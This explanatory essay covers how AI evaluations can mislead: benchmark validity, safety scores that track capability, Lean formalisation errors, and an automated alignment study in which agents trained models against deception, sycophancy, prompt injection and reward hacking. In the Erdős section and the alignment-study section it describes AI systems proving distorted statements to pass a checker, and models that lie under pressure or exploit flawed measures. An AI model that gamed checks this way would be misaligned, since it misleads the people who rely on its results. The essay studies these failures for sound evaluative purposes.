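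Of the 445 papers, about 41% defined what they meant to measure in a way the reviewers considered widely agreed, 37% gave a definition the reviewers considered contested, and 22% gave none. Definitions in alignment benchmarks were often contested, and the review gives "harmlessness" as an example. A contested definition isn't necessarily a mistake, since a benchmark for harmlessness has to adopt some account of harm. Readers can at least see which account it adopted, whereas they have to guess if the paper gives no definition.

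Bean and colleagues found other weaknesses in the link from score to construct. Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks, and 12% took their questions only from readily available datasets. About a fifth required a structured output format, such as JSON, for at least some answers. A model that gives the right answer but misplaces a bracket may then lose the mark, which is construct-irrelevant difficulty unless the benchmark is also meant to test formatting. Only 53% of the papers offered evidence that their benchmark was valid, and 35% compared it with other benchmarks for a similar construct. Convergent evidence requires at least that comparison.

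Only 16% of the papers, or about 71, used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. The others gave readers no statistical basis for judging whether a gap between two models was larger than chance would produce. This problem is separate from poor validity, since a score can be precise and still measure the wrong thing, as with Arena's votes.

The review itself depended on judgment. Two reviewers independently read a sample of 46 papers, and their average agreement was 0.524 on a version of kappa, well above chance but far from perfect. With other reviewers, the split between "agreed" and "contested" might have differed by several points. The review also excludes benchmarks that companies released without formal peer review, so it is better evidence about academic practice than about the figures in launch announcements.

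Bean and colleagues applied their recommendations to GSM8K, a popular set of grade-school mathematics problems, and thought it met them fairly well. Its makers defined the task clearly, wrote new questions and reported variation over several runs. But models did noticeably worse on questions of the same kind written later, which suggests that some models were trained on the originals. Bean and colleagues consider GSM8K generally valid as a measure of grade-school mathematics, but are more doubtful when people treat its results as a measure of "logical reasoning".

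### Estimating the abilities behind the scores

If no single benchmark can be trusted to measure an ability, researchers can look for patterns across many of them. Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, a master's thesis by one of the review's authors, started from the latent factor model that psychologists use for human test scores:

x = Lf + e

Here x is the list of one AI model's benchmark scores, and f is a shorter list of its hidden abilities, which psychologists call factors. L is a table of loadings, which show how strongly each ability affects each benchmark, and e is the error specific to each score, such as the effect of a confusing instruction. Suppose a benchmark of maths word problems has a loading of 0.5 on reading and 0.7 on arithmetic. A model with abilities of 1 in reading and 2 in arithmetic would have an expected score of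 0.5 × 1 + 0.7 × 2 = 1.9 on the standardised scale.

Researchers observe only x and estimate the rest from how scores vary together across many models. These estimates make convergent and discriminant validity precise. Two mathematics benchmarks should both load substantially on the same factor, and a history quiz should load less on it.

Kearns fitted this model to the scores of 4,395 language models on 19 tasks from BIG-Bench Hard, such as detecting sarcasm and tracking objects as people swap them. The average rank correlation between pairs of tasks was 0.64. One factor accounted for 72% of the variation that the tasks shared, and 15 of the 19 tasks loaded most heavily on it. Ilić and Gignac had earlier found a similar factor and named it "artificial general ability".

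Kearns argued that this factor was mainly a stand-in for model size, meaning the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), since larger models tend to do better at everything. But size accounts for only about 47% of the differences between models on the factor. When Kearns removed the estimated effect of size from every score, the average correlation between tasks fell to 0.48, so the tasks still had a good deal in common. Models of the same size can also differ greatly in the quality of their training.

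The thesis proposes a "structured capabilities model" to deal with this. The model makes each ability depend on the logarithm of model size and stretches the score scale near its ends, so that a rise from 95% to 98% counts for more than a rise from 50% to 53%. With both changes, three factors replace the single dominant one, accounting for 41%, 36% and 14% of the shared variation. Kearns concluded that the general factor was illusory.

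The results don't quite support that conclusion. Kearns also fitted a version that stretched the scale but left out model size, and its three main factors accounted for 41%, 37% and 14%. Changing the scale was apparently enough to break up the general factor, and adding size made little further difference. Language models therefore seemed to have one general ability or several depending on whether the analyst used raw or stretched percentages, and neither choice is unreasonable.

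Naming the factors takes further judgment. The factor that Kearns associates with simple counting and parsing also loads strongly on recommending films, and it isn't obvious what ability these tasks share.

A better test is whether the estimated abilities predict scores on a task that the analysis left out. Kearns's method predicted better than an established alternative on 12 of 19 tasks and had a lower average error (1.16 against 1.47). However, the difference wasn't statistically significant (p = 0.64), and about 70% of it came from one task about sequences of events. This is a sensible way to test claims about validity, but these data are too weak to show that the method has found the right abilities.

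### When benchmarks agree with one another

The high correlations suggest a good reply to many of the worries about validity. If scores on nearly all benchmarks rise and fall together, a team that wants to know which models are generally more capable can choose almost any reasonable set. Each benchmark has its own faults, but these largely average out, so it would matter little whether GPQA or GSM8K is the better test.

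The size of this effect is easy to estimate. Ilić and Gignac found an average correlation of 0.73 between the tests in their data. Assume that every pair of benchmarks has this correlation r, and let two teams each average k benchmarks with none in common. A standard formula from test theory gives the correlation between the two averages:

kr / (1 + (k − 1)r)

With five benchmarks each, the result is 0.93. Two teams that chose entirely different benchmarks would still rank a wide range of models in much the same way. The choice of benchmarks probably doesn't affect the verdict on a claim that this year's leading models are more capable than those of three years ago.

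The reply is much weaker for models with similar scores. Suppose scores vary between models with a standard deviation of 15 points and follow a bell curve. If one model leads another by six points on the first team's average, then even with a correlation of 0.93 there is about a one-in-four chance that the second team will find it behind. Cronbach and Meehl would let one test stand in for another only if the two correlate so highly that neither has any appreciable reliable variation of its own. Top models also tend to have similar scores on older benchmarks. *EvalSafetyGap* (Ulurmak and Kurban, 2026) cites a study in which 29 of 60 widely used benchmarks had lost much of their power to separate the best systems.

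Relying on correlations between benchmarks makes it harder to claim that any one of them measures a specific ability. Kearns gives the example of two mathematics benchmarks, MATH and FrontierMath. If scores on MATH are no more closely related to scores on FrontierMath than to scores on a geography quiz, then a high score on MATH is weak evidence of anything specifically mathematical. The model may solve the problems well, but its scores don't justify treating mathematical ability as separate from doing well on benchmarks generally. A company therefore can't consistently dismiss criticism of its mathematics benchmark by saying that all benchmarks agree and then advertise the result as a breakthrough in mathematics.

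Correlations between models are also weak evidence about the effect of changing one model, which is what most research claims are about. Cronbach and Meehl discuss a similar problem with coaching. If coaching improves a pupil's schoolwork as well as their test score, the test is responding to real intellectual improvement. If only the score rises, the test is a poor measure of intellect for coached pupils, however well it worked on everyone else. Method A might likewise raise a coding score by teaching the model habits that suit one benchmark. The team could check for this by running the old and new models on other coding benchmarks, where scores should rise if the claim is right, and on unrelated ones, where they should rise less if method A is specific to coding.

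### Safety scores that rise with capability

A high correlation with general capability is a more serious problem in safety research, because researchers usually want to know whether a model became safer in a way that greater capability alone wouldn't achieve. *Safetywashing* (2024) tested dozens of chat models and found that many safety benchmarks correlated highly with capability. A developer could train a larger model, do no new safety work, and still report a higher score on such a benchmark. The title is the paper's term for presenting capability gains as safety progress.

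Cronbach and Meehl used a correlation to calculate how much of a test's variation is irrelevant to the property it is meant to measure. If creativity is defined as independent of knowledge, and a creativity test correlates 0.40 with arithmetic knowledge, then at least 0.40², or 16%, of the test's reliable variation is irrelevant to creativity. By the same reasoning, if safety is defined as independent of capability, and a safety benchmark correlates 0.80 with general capability, then 64% of the benchmark's variation would be explained by something other than safety.

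That proviso is open to dispute. A model with more medical knowledge will give fewer dangerous answers to worried parents. The parents don't care whether the improvement came from safety training, so for them the capability is part of safety. But a researcher who claims that a training method makes models safer has to separate safety from capability.

One way to adjust a safety score for capability is to compare each model with others of similar capability. Suppose a small model scores 60 on a safety benchmark where models of its capability average 52, and a large model scores 70 where its peers average 74. The large model's raw score is ten points higher, but it is four points below its peers' average, while the small model is eight points above. A customer choosing between them should probably look at the raw scores. The adjusted scores are better evidence about the developers' safety methods,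 though they depend on which benchmarks define capability and which models count as peers. Arena faced much the same choice over adjusting votes for style.

Looking for safety benchmarks with a low correlation isn't enough. *Safetywashing* warns that a low correlation doesn't necessarily indicate a benchmark's quality, and a benchmark that assigned scores by coin toss would have almost no correlation with anything. Researchers still need convergent evidence that the benchmark tracks the harmful behaviour they want to measure.

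Later work has not settled the question for newer models. Ulurmak and Kurban reviewed 373 studies published up to mid-2026 and found no protocol covering several aspects of safety that evaluators had applied consistently to the leading models. They describe the relationship between capability and robustness to misuse as still poorly characterised. They also collected public evidence on ten models and recommend reporting capability, safety behaviour and developer disclosure separately, because a combined safety score would hide differences among them. They acknowledge that ten models and mixed sources can't establish how strongly safety and capability are related. The 2024 correlations are therefore a good reason to check any safety benchmark against capability, but they don't reliably predict the result for a model released this year.

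### Choosing a point on a causal chain

Many outcomes that researchers measure are steps toward something they care about more. For example, people with frequent irregular heartbeats after a heart attack are more likely to die, and in the 1980s doctors commonly gave them drugs that suppressed the irregular beats. The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) tested whether this saved lives. It assigned patients to a drug or a placebo only after establishing that a drug suppressed their irregular beats, so by that measure the treatment worked. But patients given either of two drugs, encainide or flecainide, died at more than twice the rate of those on placebo.

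An outcome that stands in for a later one, as the irregular beats did for death, is called a surrogate outcome. In simplified form, the effect of a treatment on the final outcome is

ab + c

where a is its effect on the surrogate, b is the effect of the surrogate on the final outcome, and c is everything the treatment does by other routes. Doctors had measured a. They had assumed b from the fact that patients with more irregular beats died more often, but a badly damaged heart could cause both the irregular beats and the deaths, and then suppressing the beats might help very little. The harm came through c, which nobody could learn about by counting beats.

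A benchmark score is often a surrogate in this sense. Models with higher coding scores may generally be more useful to programmers, just as patients with fewer irregular heartbeats generally lived longer. But a method that raises the score could still make a model less useful, perhaps by making the code it writes harder to maintain.

The measured effect of AI on programming can depend heavily on whether a study counts coding activity, software releases or downloads. In a study that MIT Sloan described in *AI boosts worker productivity* (2026), Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180%. Software releases rose by 30%, and downloads showed no corresponding increase. If the 180% and 30% increases applied to the same programmers, each release would have taken more than twice as much coding activity as before.

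A vendor who advertises the 180% and a sceptic who replies that people weren't downloading more software could both be right, because they are answering different questions. Coding activity is the right outcome for a claim that AI helps programmers produce code, and releases are better for a claim that it helps them finish things. Testing whether the public gets more useful software requires looking at downloads or a later outcome, such as revenue or what people do with the programs.

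Later outcomes aren't always better, however. Downloads depend on advertising, habit and how much time people have to try new software, and a coding assistant changes none of these much. If more releases compete for the same attention, total downloads could stay flat even though each program has improved. The benefit might also take years to appear, or go to programmers as saved time. An early outcome is easier to attribute to the AI but further from what most people want from it, so the researcher has to decide, before counting anything, how much ease of attribution to give up for relevance.

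## Formal proofs: what a proof checker leaves to people

In mathematics, a computer can check a proof directly, so a researcher often doesn't need an early outcome that stands in for a later one. Harald Helfgott claimed in 2013 to have proved that every odd number greater than 5 is the sum of three primes. His argument eventually grew to more than 500 pages, which is a lot for a referee to check. Quanta Magazine's *Transformation*, a weekly column on AI and mathematics, reports that the proof passed formal verification in November 2026. Someone who only wants to know whether the result is true no longer has to read the proof.

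### What Lean checks

Lean is a proof assistant, a program in which people or AI systems write mathematics as code. The author first writes the statement in Lean's language, using definitions that mostly come from a shared library called Mathlib, and then writes a proof. Lean expands the proof into very small steps, and a small program called the kernel checks that each one follows from the axioms, the definitions and the earlier steps. Users have to trust the kernel but not the author, though they should check that the author hasn't added an axiom or used the keyword `sorry`, which makes Lean accept a claim without proof.

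A proof checker's verdict involves much less judgment than a test suite's, because a proof covers every case in the statement. Unlike the best of many leaderboard scores, a proof that a model finds after 999 failures is as good as one it finds on the first try.

People still have to decide whether the formal statement and the definitions behind it match what the mathematician meant, and whether the result matters. The survey *From Solvers to Research* (2026) notes that a proof of a weakened formal version doesn't by itself settle the intended conjecture.

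### How a false claim becomes provable

Suppose someone conjectures that n² − 10n is never negative when n is 0, 1, 2 and so on. This is false, since n = 1 gives −9. But a person typing the conjecture into Lean might declare n to be a natural number, and Lean's subtraction on natural numbers returns 0 when the true answer would be negative, so 1 − 10 = 0. The formal version then means only that a natural number is at least 0, which takes one short line to prove. If the person declares n to be an integer instead, subtraction works as usual and the false claim cannot be proved.

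Lean has such conventions because its functions must return a value for every permitted input. Division by zero also returns 0, so Lean can prove that 1/x = 0 has a real solution, x = 0. In both cases the kernel checks the proof correctly, but the person who wrote the statement forgot a convention or forgot to require that x isn't zero.

These default values are harder to notice inside a definition. *Navier-Stokes lost in translation* (Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, 2026) defines m as the smallest natural number n for which a given equation has no solution in natural numbers. The equation x + y = n has no such n, because x = n and y = 0 is always a solution. Lean's function for the smallest element of a set returns 0 when the set is empty. Code that uses this function therefore sets m to 0 and can then prove facts about 1/(m + 1), although m doesn't exist.

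Bastounis and colleagues also show that no program can detect every case of this kind, even if it could solve the halting problem (deciding whether any given program will eventually stop). This is probably less damaging in practice than it sounds, because the result concerns programs that must handle every possible equation, including very awkward ones. A translator who can't tell whether m exists can also write "if m exists" into the statement, though this changes the claim slightly.

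### The Erdős problems

The mathematician Paul Erdős left hundreds of open problems, which Thomas Bloom of the University of Manchester collects on a website. AI companies like to test their systems on these problems. According to Quanta Magazine (2026), Erdős stated some of them ambiguously, and Bloom had to work out the most sensible version of each of those.

In November 2025, an AI system called Aristotle, from the company Harmonic, proved Erdős Problem #124 in Lean without human help. Nguyễn's *Erdos 124 AI Solution* (2025), a thread on the Lean community's forum, records how people then checked the result. Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London, replied that somebody who knew the problem had to confirm first that the statement was right. Bloom confirmed that the proof was correct and that Erdős had asked this question. But Erdős had posed two versions of it, and Aristotle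 had solved the easier one, which appeared in two fairly obscure collections in 1997. The proof apparently had no bearing on the harder version, from a 1996 paper.

Mindplex's *Harmonic’s AI Aristotle claims solution to historic math puzzle* quotes the mathematician Terence Tao, who explained that Erdős had left out a key hypothesis, so the easier version followed from a known result. Nobody had noticed this until Aristotle solved it. The formal statement therefore matched what Erdős wrote, but possibly not what he meant. Bloom thought Erdős might have miswritten the harder problem but called this pure speculation, and Erdős died in 1996, so he can't be asked.

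The original text of Problem #728 had a more obvious hole. It asks for natural numbers a, b and n such that a and b are both greater than εn, a! b! divides n! (a + b − n)!, and

a + b > n + C log n.

If a = b = n, then a! b! and n! (a + b − n)! both equal n! × n!, so the first divides the second. Both a and b exceed εn for any ε below 1, and a + b = 2n exceeds n + C log n once n is large. This choice therefore solves the problem as written, without any interesting mathematics. *Formal Conjectures* (2026), which describes a collection of open problems written in Lean, reports that the source had omitted an upper limit on a + b and the requirement that ε be small. The corrected version includes both conditions, and the upper limit rules out a = b = n for large n.

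*Resolution of Erdős Problem #728* (2026) reports that Kevin Barreto's first AI-assisted proof settled one version of the problem while the people working on it were still unsure what Erdős had meant. The write-up now counts the problem as fully resolved by AI, with no earlier human solution found. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) describes it as minor and within reach of known methods. The kernel can't check whether a result is new. The same notes report that Problem #397, for which an AI system also produced a proof, turned out to be a question from China's 2012 selection test for the International Mathematical Olympiad.

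People have responded partly by taking more care over the statement. For Problem #367, Boris Alexeev, a mathematician at Harmonic, let Aristotle complete the formal proof but wrote the final statement by hand. Feedbagel's *AI-Assisted Mathematical Problem Solving* describes this as a guard against AI exploits. An AI system that succeeds whenever Lean accepts its code can succeed with an easy, distorted statement as well as with a hard, faithful one.

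Google DeepMind chose human graders to check its Aletheia agent's solutions to Erdős problems. In Asher's *DeepMind's Aletheia Erdos problem* (2026), another thread on the Lean forum, Barreto says that he pushed for automatic formalisation but that the team rejected it because of the effort of checking that the formal statements were right. The graders found 137 solutions fundamentally flawed and 63 technically correct. Joseph Myers argued in the thread that formalisation could help separate these two groups but could not establish whether the correct solutions proved anything interesting. If Myers is right, the experts might have had to read only about 63 formal statements, plus any in which the AI had proved a distorted version of its problem.

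People also have to choose which problems are worth solving. For the benchmark described in *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026), Bloom selected 68 of 652 open problems for their interest and difficulty. With a budget of $300 per problem, GPT-6 Astra settled 3% of them, or about two. The score would presumably have been higher on Erdős problems that nobody had seriously attempted.

### Who judges a translation

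Writing mathematics in Lean by hand is slow, so companies increasingly use AI systems to translate ordinary mathematics into Lean, a process called autoformalisation. The share of translations that count as successful depends heavily on who judges them. In spring 2026, Meta announced that it had translated 26 textbooks, producing 45,000 declarations (definitions and theorems) that Lean accepted. Meta claimed to have formalised 56% of the target statements in one of the books. Jack McCarthy, a critic on the Lean forum, couldn't find one statement without a fatal error and put the true figure at 0%. Another critic, Brian Nugent, looked at the algebraic geometry book and found that the AI had apparently succeeded only on material already in Mathlib.

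Bastounis and colleagues, who collected these reactions, note that Meta had mainly used other AI systems to check whether the translations were faithful. Two people's readings aren't a systematic audit, and the other 24 books may be better. But all 45,000 declarations had passed the kernel, so that check couldn't have revealed the problem.

Experts have judged more recent projects more favourably. *Transformation* reports that experts accepted Anthropic's September 2026 formalisation of Fermat's Last Theorem, and that independent experts were satisfied with four large formalisations from the startup Axiom Math. But the Fermat project was much easier to judge than Meta's because its main purpose was to prove one famous statement.

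Even when it proves the right statement, a Lean proof doesn't show that the accompanying paper is correct. Bastounis and colleagues gave GPT-6 Astra a bad proof that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative for x ≥ −1. The proof factorises the expression as (x − 1)(x + 1)² instead of (x − 1)²(x + 1). When they asked for the same argument in Lean, the model returned a proof with the right factors. Lean accepted it, but the original proof was still wrong.

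They found a similar mismatch in a far more important case. In September 2026, OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* announced a proof that solutions to the standard equations of fluid motion can break down in finite time. OpenAI published a paper and a Lean formalisation. One estimate in the paper requires control over four extra derivatives of a function, while the closest Lean result requires five and is therefore weaker. Elsewhere, the Lean code proves a different bound on the effect of pressure, using a substantially different argument.

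Bastounis and colleagues don't claim the paper is wrong, and they accept that the Lean code proves the theorem. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026) reports OpenAI's reply that its models may have found two distinct proofs. Two proofs would reassure anyone who only wants to know whether the theorem is true, but a mathematician who wants to reuse the paper's methods still needs somebody to referee the paper, because Lean checked a different argument.

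People also need to read the theorem carefully. According to The Dreamers, a website, the proof covers two of the prize problem's official alternatives, which allow a smooth external force to drive the fluid. It doesn't settle whether a fluid can break down without such a force, which many people would take to be the question.

### OpenAI's 722 manuscripts

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts from an unreleased model, grouped into 372 families of related results. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* reports that the company had posed about 4,000 problems. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that OpenAI claims to have fully solved 63% of the 372 problems it reported on, and special cases of another 27%.

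Signal Desk's *‘Pure insanity’* (2026) reports OpenAI's figure of 300 main results with Lean proofs, out of 719 manuscripts remaining after three withdrawals. Dividing results by manuscripts gives about 42%, though *Transformation* says about a third. One family can contain several manuscripts, so the 42% isn't the share of the 372 problems that have a machine-checked answer. OpenAI warned that some results without a formal proof could contain errors.

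OpenAI withdrew the three manuscripts a day after the release. Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026) explains that a sign error had invalidated a central argument, along with a construction in two papers that depended on it. None of the three had a Lean proof, as thezvi notes in *New Math from OpenAI* (2026). Lean's kernel would have caught this kind of mistake. OpenAI also revised 14 other manuscripts, with changes that included corrected claims and clearer hypotheses. Lean wouldn't necessarily prevent those faults, because a paper can misstate a result that the accompanying code states correctly.

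When Leech and colleagues wrote on 10 October, nobody had confirmed that the formal statements matched the original problems. This should be quick for some results, such as a 199-page paper's claim that the Riemann zeta function, whose zeros govern how the primes are spaced, has no zeros with real part above 7/8. The formal statement is nine lines long and uses Mathlib's existing definition of the function, so a number theorist could probably check it in one sitting. The release's 62-page paper on Hilbert's tenth problem for fractions is harder to assess because it depends on two other new results from the same release, which nobody had confirmed either.

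Many mathematicians were impressed by the results but unhappy with how OpenAI released them. Buzzard looked at 30 manuscripts in his field and told New Scientist that only seven seemed relevant and only one had a Lean proof. Alex Townsend of Cornell University thought OpenAI should have announced the verified manuscripts first. In Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026), a mathematician reports that a senior colleague found one paper so unintelligible that he would have rejected it as a journal editor. Formal verification doesn't fix that problem. In an open letter in September, 25 Fields Medal winners had argued that mathematicians want understanding, and that solving problems is only a proxy for it.

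### How much reading the checker saves

A proof checker saves readers the most work when a proof is long and its statement is short and familiar. Anthropic's formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem has about 13 million lines, but a reader has to check only the one-line statement and the definitions behind it. The checker can also catch errors that referees missed. Axiom Math says it found 96 errors, all minor and correctable, in 47 published papers while formalising the classification of finite simple groups.

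If Mathlib lacks the definitions that a statement needs, someone has to write them and someone else has to check them. In November 2025, Buzzard gave the example of the Birch and Swinnerton-Dyer conjecture, which equates two quantities attached to an elliptic curve. Mathlib had a definition of elliptic curves but not of either quantity. A reader of a formal proof would have had to check both new definitions, and any others they relied on, to know what the short final statement meant.

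Bastounis and colleagues warn that one mistranslated statement in Mathlib could invalidate everything that builds on it. This danger is serious for definitions but much less so for theorems. If a theorem has a misleading name but a valid proof, later proofs can still use it safely, because the kernel uses only its formal content. A wrong definition can change the meaning of every later statement that mentions it.

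A whole library also takes much longer to read than one theorem. At five minutes each, Meta's 45,000 declarations would take 3,750 hours to read, or roughly two years of full-time work. OpenAI's 300 formal statements would take only 25 hours at that pace, but no single reader knows all the fields involved, and statements at the edge of research will often need more than five minutes.

A proof checker saves outside mathematicians no effort if a company keeps its work private. On 26 October, OpenAI announced that its model had proved the existence of Yang–Mills theory, part of another Millennium Prize problem. It withheld the 1,147-page proof while a committee of five physicists considered what to do with it, so outside mathematicians had no proof to referee or formal statement to read.

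## An automated alignment study examined choice by choice

A proof checker needs an exact statement, and nobody has one for honesty or resistance to manipulation. In their August 2026 study, Chen and colleagues instead chose several benchmarks for each of ten alignment failures and let AI agents search for training methods that raised the scores. They argued that this work is comparatively safe to automate because an objective benchmark determines whether a fix works. They also documented their choices in unusual detail and varied some of them, so readers can see which ones the results depend on.

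### What the agents did and found

The ten failures include sycophancy (giving in to a user's stated belief), deception (lying under pressure) and prompt injection (obeying an instruction hidden in a document or a tool's output). For each failure, the researchers chose a small open model that showed it and three to five benchmarks that measured it. Five copies of Claude Opus 4.8 then worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each copy read earlier work, wrote a training program, saw how the trained model scored, and tried again. Each program had about 30 minutes on one graphics processor.

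The agents knew which benchmarks they were working on but never saw the test questions. They couldn't train a model on answers that they or any larger model had written, so a gain had to come from the method. Another copy of Opus 4.8 read each program and rejected those that broke the rules.

The agents' best method for reducing deception targeted Gemma-2-2B, a small model from Google. When asked plainly, such a model says that the capital of Australia is Canberra, but it may say something else if the user offers a $200 tip for the answer they want to hear. The method trains the model to give the same answer under pressure as it gives when asked plainly. It also uses pairs of passages that differ only in whether a planted statement is true, so that the model learns to correct false statements without contradicting true ones.

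This method closed 82% of the gap between the untrained model's score and a perfect one. For the other failures, the best methods closed between 26% (sycophancy) and 96% (reward hacking, in which a model exploits a flawed measure of its goal). For each of the ten failures, the top-ranked method also beat the untrained model on a benchmark that the agents never worked on. The gains carried over to models 1.8 to 4.7 times larger. The selected methods also did better than the untrained models on almost every failure and conversation length in Petri, a tool in which one AI model converses with another and tries to provoke bad behaviour. These results are substantial because a method that only exploited quirks of the scored benchmarks would be unlikely to do well on all of these tests.

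### The comparison with 28 researchers

Twenty-eight people with experience in AI safety proposed 30 methods for seven of the failures, with up to eight hours for each idea. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven failures, after an average of 6.4 hours of searching. Chen and colleagues don't treat this as a direct comparison, because the humans couldn't revise an idea after seeing its score. The agents typically had about 150 scored attempts at each failure.

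The scoring rule made this handicap worse. A method had to improve every benchmark or its total score was zero. On three of the seven failures, no human idea both passed the check on general capability and scored above zero. An agent whose method scored zero could see which benchmark was responsible and fix the problem, but a human's idea had to improve every benchmark on the first try. On deception, the best human idea used the same core mechanism as the agents' winning method, so much of the difference between them may come from refinement.

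The size of the agents' lead also depends on how one summarises it. In its account of the study, Anthropic reports that the agents closed 85% of the deception gap and the humans 20%. The first figure averages the best result from each of several runs, while the second averages the results of all six human ideas. Anthropic also says that the agents' best method did 20% better than the best human one. A reader could therefore conclude that the agents were four times as good or only moderately better, depending on the comparison.

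### Which failures, benchmarks and models to use

Chen and colleagues chose failures that were widely studied and that a deployed model might plausibly show. Widely studied failures tend to have benchmarks, which the agents needed. The researchers acknowledge that some failures are too new or too rare to have benchmarks. Choosing failures this way doesn't undermine a claim about those ten, but it limits what the study can show about alignment research as a whole. Someone worried mainly about a model that behaves well until it has real power would have picked different failures, and might have found no usable benchmark for that behavior.

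Before admitting a benchmark, the researchers inspected about 25 of its examples and 25 model responses by hand. They required correct labels, some difference from the other benchmarks for the same failure, and evidence that the responses showed the intended behaviour rather than just confusion about the task. The benchmark also had to run in about 30 minutes, or they had to find a faithful substitute that did.

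Checking 25 examples is enough to catch a badly broken benchmark but not a moderately flawed one. If 5% of the labels are wrong, a random sample of 25 has about a 28% chance of containing no errors. If 10% are wrong, the chance is about 7%. The software engineers who screened SWE-bench Verified looked at every problem and still missed many bad tests. Label errors would probably not turn a large gain into a loss here, because the same labels apply before and after training. But a perfect score could be the wrong goal, since a model would have to reproduce the errors to reach it.

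The requirement that benchmarks differ is also fairly loose, since a difference in subject, data source, scorer or type of interaction is enough. All three scored benchmarks for deception come from one collection, MASK, so the 82% describes progress on lying under pressure as MASK defines it.

The researchers considered only target models with a starting score between 0.05 and 0.9 on every safety benchmark. A model below 0.05 might be unable to do the task at all, and one above 0.9 would have little left to improve. Among the models that qualified, they chose the one with the most room for improvement. This makes sense for a study of whether agents can fix failures, since the study needs a model that fails. But it excludes a model that deceives people 5% of the time, and deception at that rate is a serious problem for a company with millions of users and may be harder to train away.

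Choosing the weakest of several models can also exaggerate the gains slightly. A model that scored badly by chance on the first test would tend to do better on the second even without training. With 200 test questions and a true score of 50%, the standard error is about 3.5 points, so this effect is small compared with most of the reported gains.

### What the hidden benchmark and the audit can show

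The hidden benchmark had to probe the "same mechanism" as the scored ones, using different material. Chen and colleagues wanted to know whether a fix worked in new situations, so they kept the mechanism constant. In their example, lying under pressure and lying on instruction involve different mechanisms, and a fix for one may not help with the other.

That is a sensible way to test a narrow claim, and the hidden benchmark fits the study's own definition of deception, which mentions pressure. But under the heading "deception", many readers would expect an honest model to resist instructions to lie as well. The choice of hidden test is therefore a question of construct validity. A different researcher could have required the test to use another mechanism, and some of the ten successes might then have become failures.

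The hidden benchmarks also differ in how new their material is. For prompt injection, the hidden benchmark replaces text puzzles with an agent that uses tools. For power seeking, it uses unseen games from a collection that also supplied scored benchmarks. For privacy, it is the part of a scored benchmark on European data protection law.

The researchers then used the hidden benchmark to choose which of the leading methods to try on larger models and in Petri. They acknowledge that this makes the benchmark a validation set for those tests, and they treat Petri as the independent test. They tested the larger models on the same benchmark that had helped select the method, so those results are slightly less independent than they look.

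Petri uses new scenarios, but it instructs the auditing model to provoke the behaviour that the benchmarks measure. Claude Sonnet 4.6 both conducted the conversations and graded them, so the audit has the usual weaknesses of a judge model. The audit can show that a fix works outside the benchmarks' format, but it is much less able to reveal that the researchers defined the failure too narrowly.

The audit and the benchmarks also give very different estimates of how much the winning method reduces deception. On the audit's scale from 1 to 10, where 1 is safest, the untrained model scored 7.5 for deception in three-turn conversations, and the model trained with the winning method scored 5.7. By the study's own formula, that closes 28% of the gap to a perfect 1, compared with 82% on the benchmarks. The estimates for prompt injection are closer. Scores fell from 8.7 to 2.1, which closes 86% of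 the gap, compared with 79% on the benchmarks. Petri grades the worst behaviour anywhere in a conversation meant to provoke it, so a smaller gain in the audit doesn't make the benchmark result false.

### How the geometric mean can reverse a ranking

For each benchmark, the researchers calculate the share of the gap that a method closes:

closed = (new score − starting score) / (1 − starting score)

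A model that improves from 0.60 to 0.80 has closed half the gap between its starting score and 1.0. A model that improves from 0.90 to 0.95 has also closed half, so a small change closes a large share of the gap when the model starts near the top. Random error is magnified in the same way. With 200 questions, an error of 0.02 equals 5% of the gap for the first model and 20% for the second.

The researchers then combine the shares with a geometric mean, which multiplies n numbers and takes the nth root. Suppose method A closes 0.8, 0.2 and 0.2 of the gap on three benchmarks, and method B closes 0.35 on each:

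| | Arithmetic mean | Geometric mean |
|---|---|---|
| Method A | 0.40 | 0.32 |
| Method B | 0.35 | 0.35 |

A wins with the ordinary average and B wins with the geometric mean, although neither method's results have changed.

Chen and colleagues chose the geometric mean because it rewards methods that improve every benchmark. This suits jailbreaks because the three benchmarks represent three ways of disguising a harmful request, and an attacker can pick whichever works best. Excellent protection against one disguise is worth little if the others still succeed. If the benchmarks instead represented three situations that ordinary users meet equally often, the arithmetic mean would be easier to defend, because a large improvement in one would help a third of the users.

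The choice of average also changes the study's figures. The winning method for sycophancy closed about 68% of the gap on one benchmark and 33% on another, and the geometric mean was 26%. With three benchmarks, the third figure must have been below 10%. The ordinary average would then be about 36%, which sounds noticeably better. The 26% better reflects the weak result, but neither figure shows that the method worked well in one setting and barely at all in another.

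The researchers replaced the geometric mean in two larger experiments, where agents tried to fix ten failures at once. Many of the ten scores were already close to perfect, and a single score that didn't improve would have reduced the total to zero. The new formula multiplies the geometric mean of the scores that improved by the fraction of scores that improved. If nine scores each close 0.4 of the gap and one doesn't change, the old rule gives 0 and the new one gives 0.36. Both rules are reasonable for their purpose, but the researchers had to use their own judgment to recognize that the purpose had changed.

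### Why a 12-point fall passed the capability check

A model can avoid harmful answers by becoming worse at everything, so the researchers also tested general ability. They used 300 academic knowledge questions, 200 school mathematics problems and 200 prompts from IFEval, a benchmark for following precise instructions such as a word limit. A method failed if the trained model's 95% confidence interval on any of the three tests was entirely below the untrained model's.

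IFEval scores fell for the reported method on all ten failures, by between 9.5 and 12 points on five of them. All ten methods still passed because the intervals are wide. Suppose the untrained model follows 70% of the 200 prompts correctly and the trained model 58%. The first interval runs from about 64% to 76% and the second from about 51% to 65%. They overlap slightly, so the check finds no significant loss. Chen and colleagues calculate that a method fails only if its score falls by more than roughly 11 to 13 points.

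Requiring two intervals not to overlap is a stricter standard of proof than the usual test of the difference between two results. The standard error of the difference between 70% and 58% is about 4.8 points, so the 12-point fall is 2.5 standard errors, which most researchers would call significant. Under the usual test, several of the five methods might have failed, and the agents would have had to find gentler methods or accept lower safety scores.

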